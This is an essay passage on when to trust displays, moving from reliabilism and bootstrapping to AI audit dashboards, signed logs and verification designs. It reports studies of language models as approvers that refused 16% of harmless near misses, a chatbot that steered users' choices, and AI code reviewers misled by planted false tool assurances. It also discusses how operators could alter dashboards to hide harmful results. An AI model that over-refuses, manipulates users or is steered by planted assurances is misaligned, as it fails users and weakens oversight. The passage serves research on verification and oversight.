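Perhaps the reader needs no reasons for trusting the display, as long as it is reliable. This follows from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* gives a more careful version, which also requires that the person have no defeaters, meaning reasons to doubt the belief. On this version, a reviewer who reads a reliable dashboard and has no reason to doubt it is justified in believing what it shows, even if they have never thought about how it works.

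In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel raised a problem for this view with a story about a driver called Roxanne, which Titelbaum retells in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne's fuel gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to believe that it is or that it isn't. One morning the gauge reads "full", and she believes on that basis that the tank is full. From the reading and this belief, she infers that the gauge was right this time. She does the same on nine more days, then concludes from ten correct readings out of ten that her gauge is reliable.

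Each belief about the tank came from a reliable process, so every step seems justified under reliabilism. Yet Roxanne has not tested the gauge, because a broken one would have earned the same perfect score. Philosophers call her procedure bootstrapping. Titelbaum calls it a no-lose investigation, one that can support a claim but could never have undermined it.

Stewart Cohen gave this family of puzzles its usual name, the problem of easy knowledge, in 2002. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* describes his version, which uses coloured cards. A card looks red, so I believe it is red, and I conclude that it is the way it looks. After enough cards, I conclude that my colour vision is reliable. Cohen later conceded that the procedure has some value, because colours that kept shifting would have been a warning. But I would reach the same conclusion if red things always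 looked green to me.

A dashboard can't prove its own accuracy either. Topic counts that don't add up to the stated total would reveal a fault, but counts that do add up are only weak evidence that the page is correct, because a page can be consistently false. A line at the bottom that reads "This page matches the signed log" is just another statement from the same source, and a faulty dashboard could display it too.

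Requiring the reader to know that the source is reliable before believing it raises a problem that *Frictional Coherentism* (Wright, 2011) discusses. People could hardly find out that perception is reliable without using perception, so the requirement threatens to leave them knowing nothing. But dropping it seems to permit Roxanne's reasoning.

Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne goes wrong. David Barnett argues that nobody may rely on a questionable source for anything, including its own reliability. On this view, she went wrong on the first morning, when she believed the gauge about the tank. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, think a complete ban on such reasoning goes too far and that modest restrictions are enough to protect reliabilism from the objection. *Easy knowledge*, a reply to Cohen, questions whether his problem case is possible as he describes it.

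A reviewer can test a display before the outcome is known. Perception is a hard case because people have nothing else to test it with, but Roxanne could check the gauge by putting a measuring stick in the tank, and a reviewer can check a dashboard against its log. The log may itself need to be checked against a record kept by a second writer. Suppose a working gauge agrees with the stick 95% of the time and a faulty one 25% of the time. If the gauge had an even chance of working beforehand, three agreements in a row raise that chance to about 98%. If Roxanne instead compares the gauge with itself, a working gauge and a faulty one both agree 100% of the time, so the chance stays at 50% however often she looks.

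Ludwig Wittgenstein made much the same point in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with the example of a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that its contents are true. The extra copies would reveal a smudge or a missing page in the first, and opening a dashboard on a second computer would reveal a fault in the first computer, but neither check would reveal a mistake made at the source, because every copy would contain it.

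### What a green mark is worth

How much a display adds can be put into numbers. Suppose that 5% of audits hide a serious failure, and that a dashboard shows a green mark for 99% of sound audits. The remaining question is how often it also shows green for failures. If *h* is that share, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an audit with a green mark hides a failure:

P(failure, given green) = 0.05*h* / (0.05*h* + 0.95 × 0.99)

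Among 10,000 audits, 500 hide a failure and 9,500 are sound.

| Share of failures that get a green mark | Sound audits with green | Failures with green | Chance that green hides a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,405 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 90%, because the audited party controls the display | 9,405 | 450 | 4.6% |
| 99% | 9,405 | 495 | 5.0% |

A green mark on the better display lowers the risk from 5% to about 0.5%. The same mark on a display that the audited party controls lowers it only to about 4.6%. If failures show a green mark 99% of the time, the mark carries no information, because sound audits show it just as often.

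The table also shows that a process can be usually right and still need checking. The display that the audited party controls gives the right answer for 9,455 of the 10,000 audits, or about 95%. A green tick pasted on every page would be right for 9,500. Both are usually right because most audits are sound. A reliabilist can sensibly reply that the relevant reliability is how well the display separates failures from sound audits. But if so, how often a dashboard has been right in the past is a poor reason to believe it.

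A missing green mark deserves attention even on the controlled display. Only 145 audits would lack one, and 50 of those (34%) would contain a failure, compared with 83% on the better display. People who control a display have reason to avoid showing bad news, so any bad news it does show is more credible than good news.

Readers often do not know who controls the display. If there is a 10% chance that the audited party controls it, the risk behind a green mark is 0.95%, nearly double the 0.53% for a display known to be independent. Looking at the mark again adds no evidence. A reader who counted the second look as evidence would be making the newspaper reader's mistake, and for the independent display would calculate a risk of 0.05%, a tenth of the correct figure.

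These figures depend on the 5% starting probability, and there is a long-running dispute about where such probabilities should come from. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, argues that reliabilism can help with this problem and that the mathematics of probability can solve some of reliabilism's own problems. A natural way for auditors to get a starting figure is to open some logs in full and count the failures.

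It is harder to measure how often failures get a green mark, because failures are rare. Suppose a regulator opens 100 logs and finds five failures, none of which had a green mark. A display that showed green for 45% of failures would still produce this result one time in 20. With such a display, the chance that a log with a green mark was a failure would be 2.3%.

Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose reading the log takes one day and, optimistically, always reveals the failure. With a 0.5% risk, reading the log is worthwhile if approving a failed system would do more harm than losing about 190 days' work. With a 4.6% risk, the threshold is only 22 days. A company choosing a chatbot to suggest recipes might reasonably rely on the green mark on an independent display. A regulator approving a chatbot that advises on medicines should have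 somebody read the log at either level of risk.

### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

All this assumes a reader who asks how likely the display is to be wrong. People who trust something mostly don't ask. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes one form of trust as an attitude of not questioning that something will do its job. A person who trusts in this way is disposed to accept at once that the thing will work, and also to dismiss questions about whether to accept it.

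A novice climber hanging from a rope relies on it completely but keeps worrying about it, and so does not yet trust it. An experienced climber trusts the rope enough to stop thinking about it and concentrate on the climb. This trust may rest on careful inquiry, since a climber can inspect a rope and then stop questioning it. Strong enough evidence can still overturn it. Nguyen thinks people need this trust because their attention is limited, and nobody could function while questioning every step on the pavement and every item on a shopping list.

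Most philosophers have held that only people and organisations can be trusted. The usual accounts of trust involve some attitude towards the trusted party, and *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a standard one, optimism that the other person will take care of things as agreed. Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by how people react when it fails. They feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, but only disappointed when a shelf breaks.

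Nguyen accepts this test but points out that people do speak of betrayal by objects, such as the ground after an earthquake or their own failing memory. He argues that trust makes a thing part of how a person thinks and acts, so its failure feels like the failure of one's own hand. Sanford Goldberg suggests instead that people who feel betrayed by a phone are really blaming its makers. Nguyen replies that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope cares about what it has been through, not about the manufacturer's intentions. This reply is convincing for ropes, but Goldberg's suggestion fits dashboards better because the operator can change what a dashboard shows at any time.

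Nguyen's account describes what trust is without requiring it to be justified, so a person can trust a bad rope. He says trust goes wrong when gullible people let new sources and technologies into their thinking too readily. Trust saves effort by removing checks, which also makes it dangerous. Complex technology adds to the risk because a company can alter a search engine without its users noticing, and they will go on trusting it. Similarly, if a safety board tests its dashboard in March and then stops questioning it, the board is also trusting whatever software the operator installs in April.

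Carter's *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust* offers a rival account, in which trusting is a performance with an aim and so can go well or badly. That makes it easier to say when trust is a mistake. But Nguyen gives a useful example of how trust and doubt can coexist. A scientist who studies the failings of human memory may doubt memory in general and still accept, without question, her memory of what she had for breakfast. A board could do something similar by having someone test the dashboard regularly while its members accept each day's figures. The members would not have to be suspicious all the time, which the experiments on automation bias suggest they would not manage.

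### When clarity ends an inquiry too early

A display can also stop people from asking questions before they have good reason to trust it. In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), Nguyen distinguishes understanding something from feeling that one understands it. People can't investigate everything fully, so they need a rough signal that they have thought enough, and he suggests that the feeling of clarity is one such signal. Anyone who can produce that feeling artificially can get people to stop investigating before they find the flaws.

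A false feeling of understanding can be a shallow imitation, as long as it comes early enough. It comes from being able to sort, connect and explain things easily, which both conspiracy theories and the scoring systems of large institutions let people do. At a university where Nguyen once worked, staff coded students' test results under headings such as "Critical Thinking", and software passed the scores up to the department and then to the university's "Core Values". He could see how each number supported the next, which felt like insight into whether the students were well educated.

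This could happen without anyone at the university being dishonest. Institutions have good reason to adopt such systems, since numbers are easy to combine and compare. Problems arise when people use the numbers to judge things they don't measure. A pass rate on a dashboard can be useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot, but it may also give a board the false impression that it understands how the chatbot fails.

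Nguyen calls the idea a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. He cites research showing that people are more likely to believe statements that are familiar or printed in a legible font. The evidence about displays is mixed. The failed replications on charts count against the simple idea that tidy presentation makes people believe a claim, but HANSEL raised confidence much more than accuracy, which fits the hypothesis better.

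J. D. Trout, another philosopher, goes further than Nguyen and argues that scientists should largely ignore the feeling of understanding and judge an explanation by whether its predictions succeed. Nguyen answers that this is good advice for a research community that has decades to work, but of little use to someone who has to decide today. Their positions conflict less in an audit, because comparing a few of the dashboard's figures with the log is a test in Trout's sense and takes only minutes.

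The psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach defend the shortcut of judging a statement's truth by how easy it is to take in. They calculate that ease is a good guide to truth when people meet more true statements than false ones, and that it becomes a better guide as the proportion of true statements rises. Nguyen accepts this but replies that others can exploit the habit by making false statements easy to take in. He recommends learning to be suspicious of ideas that are pleasant, effortless and seem to explain everything. However, who controls a display is a better reason for suspicion than how clear it is, because well-designed honest dashboards are easy to read too, and a reviewer who distrusted all of them would waste a good deal of time.

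## Ways to keep the display tied to the record

The most direct remedy is a program that checks the signature and then displays only the bytes it verified, as W3C advises. This would have prevented most of the email and PDF failures, but the program could still display those bytes misleadingly, for example as white text on a white background. Designers have also tried to limit what a signed file can contain and which programs may display it.

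### Trustworthy viewers and restricted formats

Scheibelhofer's viewer keeps the signed data and the stylesheet that turns it into a page in separate files. A trusted authority signs the stylesheet to certify that it accurately displays one type of document on one type of device. For example, a ministry could publish a format and a stylesheet for sales contracts. Anyone could then write a contract, but not even its author could influence how it looked.

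Before displaying anything, the viewer checks that it recognises the type of document and that the device has the necessary characters. The viewer must display all the content that the signature covers. If it can't, it has to reject the document or at least warn the reader.

A regulator could sign a template for AI test results in the same way. The company whose chatbot was being tested would supply the log but could not choose to round 99.6% up to 100%. Upkeep would be a burden, because ten log formats on three kinds of device would need 30 signed templates. If the regulator's template contained a careless rounding rule, every company's results would have the same fault. Scheibelhofer's design also excludes the hardware and operating system, so it gives no protection on a computer that an attacker already controls.

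Displaying the raw data would still require trust. As Scheibelhofer points out, even a page of ones and zeros depends on a convention about which symbol stands for which bit, and few people could read it.

Veromann (2021), in *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture*, tried to improve a signing system that people use every day. By 2021, Estonians had made more than 600 million digital signatures with their identity cards and similar tools. When they sign on a website, the site sends their computer only a hash. They have no independent view of the document when they enter their PIN, so they have to trust that the hash belongs to the document they mean to sign.

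In Veromann's first prototype, the website sends text instead of a hash. The signing program displays the text in the window where the user enters the PIN, and calculates the hash itself. The window shows about 500 characters at once and accepts a little over 8,000. It can display only plain text, one file at a time, which is enough for a bank transfer.

The second prototype sends the files to DigiDoc4, the desktop program that Estonians already use for signing. It accepts any type of file and names the website in the window's title. But DigiDoc4 does not open the files automatically, so people can sign without looking at them. A similar Latvian program displays the document, though Veromann warns that it could display some proprietary formats incorrectly.

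An AI audit log is far too long for the first prototype. A log of 1,000 exchanges with 500 characters each would be about 60 times the limit. The result a safety board needs would fit easily because it is little more than the chatbot's version, the number of prompts and the number of harmful answers. But a trusted program would have to calculate those figures from the verified log, and the board would still have to read them.

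In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested 15 language models as approvers. When the models were shown a card generated from the action itself, the share of bad requests they caught rose from 30% to 98%, but they also refused 16% of harmless near misses. The study included no human approvers.

### Refusing to show unverified records

In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor argues that designers should keep people out of security tasks whenever possible, because people often fail at them. A dashboard built on this principle would hide the figures from a log that failed its signature check, rather than show them with a red cross.

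The evidence on warnings supports blocking access instead of relying on readers to heed a warning. More than half of the bank customers who saw a full-page warning entered their passwords anyway, and a login page that refused to load would have stopped all of them. The few PDF programs that withstood the attacks on certified documents also did so by rejecting changes rather than asking the reader to judge them.

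The main objection to refusal is that it also blocks harmless records. Suppose that in every 1,000 logs, one fails its check because somebody tampered with it and 20 fail because of an expired certificate or a faulty file conversion. Then 20 of every 21 refusals would block an untampered log. Staff would soon ask for an override, and if everyone used it, refusal would work like a warning that takes an extra click to dismiss. If only one untampered log in 10,000 failed, refusal would cause little disruption. There seem to be no published figures for how often untampered AI audit logs fail their checks.

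Withholding information can also mislead people. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment with clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. Each judged three patient cases alone and six with an AI's predictions about the causes of acute respiratory failure. The software showed some clinicians every prediction and withheld the unreliable ones from others. Withholding them reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, in which clinicians missed a condition the patient had. Perhaps some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

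A dashboard that refuses to show a log should display a message such as "No result: the log failed its signature check", and the board should not be able to approve the chatbot until someone has resolved the failure. Otherwise a company could benefit from damaging a log that contained bad results. Someone would still have to open the log with another tool to find out why it failed. Cranor accepts that people must do some tasks because no alternative is feasible or affordable, and diagnosing the failure is probably one of them.

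Refusing to display evidence with an invalid signature does not help when the signature is valid but the dashboard shows the wrong content. Detecting that error requires comparing the display with the log.

### A viewer from another supplier

A reviewer can open the same signed log in a viewer from a different supplier. This requires another program and some time, but it can reveal a bug or a deliberate change in the first viewer. At Bybit, for example, a separate program that decoded the transaction could have shown that it differed from what Safe's altered page displayed.

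A second viewer helps less when both suppliers make the same mistake. Of the 22 PDF viewers that Mladenov and colleagues tested, 21 accepted at least one kind of altered document. Those 22 viewers form 231 possible pairs, and in 210 of them (91%) both viewers were vulnerable. This figure overstates the problem, because the two viewers in a pair might not have accepted the same altered file. But all the developers had worked from the same incomplete specification, so viewers from different suppliers were not fully independent.

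### How many items to compare

Someone can also pick displayed items at random and compare each with the signed log. If a share *d* of the items diverge, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

If 1% of items diverge, 299 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The same number of checks is much less likely to find a divergence when divergences are rarer. The figures in the table are for a display of 10,000 items in which no item is checked twice.

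| Items that diverge | Chance that 299 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Random checks usually catch faults that affect many items, such as a wrong time zone, but often miss a single item that somebody has deliberately altered. Suppose a dashboard lists all 1,000 test prompts and misreports only the four with harmful answers. A checker would have to compare 527 randomly chosen entries with the signed record to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four.

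Starting from the log is much quicker. A separate program can list every entry graded as harmful in the signed log, and a person can look for each one on the dashboard, which takes four comparisons in this example. A program can also recalculate every total from the full log, so nobody has to estimate them from a sample. Random checks are still useful for finding faults that nobody thought to look for.

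The 299 checks are enough only if the checker notices every mismatch. In Kortum and colleagues' mock election, 76% of the voters who examined their printed ballots found a change. A checker who noticed the same share of mismatches would need 393 checks.

The checker also has to see the same page that the board saw, and choose which items to check only after the operator can no longer change that page. An operator who knew the selection in advance could correct those items and leave errors in the rest. A perfect match does not show that the log is complete, so the checker may still need a record kept by a second writer.

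### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Other remedies change how people use the display rather than the display itself. The best-known is to have people reach their own answer before they see the machine's. This is one of several designs called cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people to make them think.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs on 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals and had to choose a substitute for the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

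| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people without AI still did much better on the questions where the advice was wrong. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a simple delay.

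Overall accuracy was about the same with and without the forcing designs. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that such designs also make people rely less on correct advice. They treat checking as a choice in which people weigh effort against benefit, which suggests that making the evidence easier to check might work better than making the advice harder to get.

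Deciding first affected professionals in a similar way. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their answers, and they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The extra step did not make the work take longer. But because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, those who saw its answers from the start did marginally better.

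Later tests of forcing designs have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Participants thought it was more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed, but those questions reduced overreliance less. Asking both kinds of question may have been no better than asking neither.

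In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that steered them towards particular choices. People without protection followed its recommendations 72% of the time. A warning at the right moment reduced this to 54%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed the chatbot 63% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate without protection. Each group had only 30 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from the written reply. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which forcing designs failed to counter a biased AI.

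There is also no evidence that seeing the evidence first makes people better at checking claims later. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 American adults practised judging health claims. Some saw an AI's answer before the evidence and others saw the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without the AI. The evidence-first group did no better, and the estimate slightly favoured the people who had seen the answer first (p = 0.052).

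*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory verification can use up scarce time, become a routine that people complete without thinking, or make people more attached to an early mistake.

An audit reviewer who has only a dashboard can't reach a decision before looking at it, because there is nothing else to base one on. The reviewer could instead grade some log entries before seeing the official grades. If the log had four harmful answers in 1,000, a random sample of 20 entries would have a 92% chance of containing none of them. The exercise would be more useful if the sample also included some answers officially graded as harmful, without identifying them. The reviewer would then have an independent opinion about the grades, but someone would still need to check the totals.

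### AI reviewers and a tool's assurances

A language model can read a log too long for any person to read in full, but it may trust another tool's description of the log. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) measured this in code reviews. Liu and Gao asked models to decide whether pieces of C and C++ code had a security flaw, and gave them notes that appeared to come from an analysis tool. Some notes were false assurances that the code contained a necessary safety check, and others were false alarms that a check was missing. Reading the code was enough to disprove either kind.

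Models found a smaller share of real flaws when given false assurances than when given true notes about the same operations. The drop was as large as 19 percentage points and was statistically significant for five of the 11 model configurations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and they improved it for two configurations. Liu and Gao attribute the difference to where models look: an alarm prompts a model to look for the check that is supposedly missing, which it then finds, whereas an assurance gives it a reason to look elsewhere.

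One DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it directly to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. The model could usually identify a false assurance, but it often didn't check unless asked.

They then tried several ways of getting models to check the assurances. Rewording them as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% at first, but on new code detection rose only from 38% to 45%, an increase that could be due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false assurance did not help.

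Checking the claims in a separate step worked better. The same model first tested each claim against the code, then reviewed the code with a list of the claims that had failed, which doubled the number of requests. On new code, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A model from Alibaba improved from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. In an earlier round, listing the failed claims raised detection by 13 points, while silently removing them raised it by only 6. This is some further reason for a dashboard to show that it has withheld a figure, although models may not respond to gaps as people do.

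A green tick beside "results verified" is an assurance of the same kind, so an AI reviewer that sees the tick may examine the log less carefully. Nobody has tested this on audit logs. Liu and Gao tested only models from four Chinese companies and ran nine of the 11 configurations with built-in reasoning mode off, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other models.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could examine the evidence itself. Suppressing this influence also removed some helpful corrections. A sensible compromise is to have the AI reviewer reach a verdict from the verified log first, and then to compare that verdict with the dashboard in a separate step. An ordinary program should do the counting, because a tick on the dashboard would not affect its count.

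### Where the proposals conflict

Many of these remedies work together, but their advocates disagree about what people can do reliably. Veromann holds that good design helps and influences users without controlling what they can do. On that view, a clear and accurate display should come first, and the reader should remain free to act on it. Cranor thinks readers often fail and would automate the decision wherever possible. Scheibelhofer takes a middle position, in which the viewing software may either reject a document it cannot display in full or warn the reader.

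People who favour independent checks worry instead that one operator may control both the display and the rule for refusing records. Barda and colleagues want several separate channels for validating a transaction, and Zhao wants a second writer. Both proposals take more resources than improving one program, and they are hard to justify if operators are nearly always honest and competent.

A trial with working audit reviewers could partly settle which approach works best. Researchers could plant divergences in some dashboards and randomly assign reviewers to an ordinary dashboard, a trustworthy viewer, a viewer that refuses unverified logs, or a dashboard with independent checks. They would count the divergences each group missed, the honest records it blocked and the hours it spent. If each reviewer saw one planted divergence, the trial would need roughly 100 reviewers per group to reliably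 distinguish a detection rate of 40% from one of 60%. The results would favor refusal if reviewers ignored accurate warnings and few honest logs failed their checks, and better displays if reviewers acted correctly once the page was accurate.

Ordinary approval records can't replace such a trial. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a record containing only "accept" or "reject" does not show whether the reviewer examined anything.

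The trial would not show how often real operators alter their displays, because the researchers would have planted the errors. Measuring that would require outsiders to compare live dashboards with their logs and publish what they found. If they checked 299 randomly chosen items and found no divergence, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of items diverged. They still could not rule out that an operator altered one important item a year.
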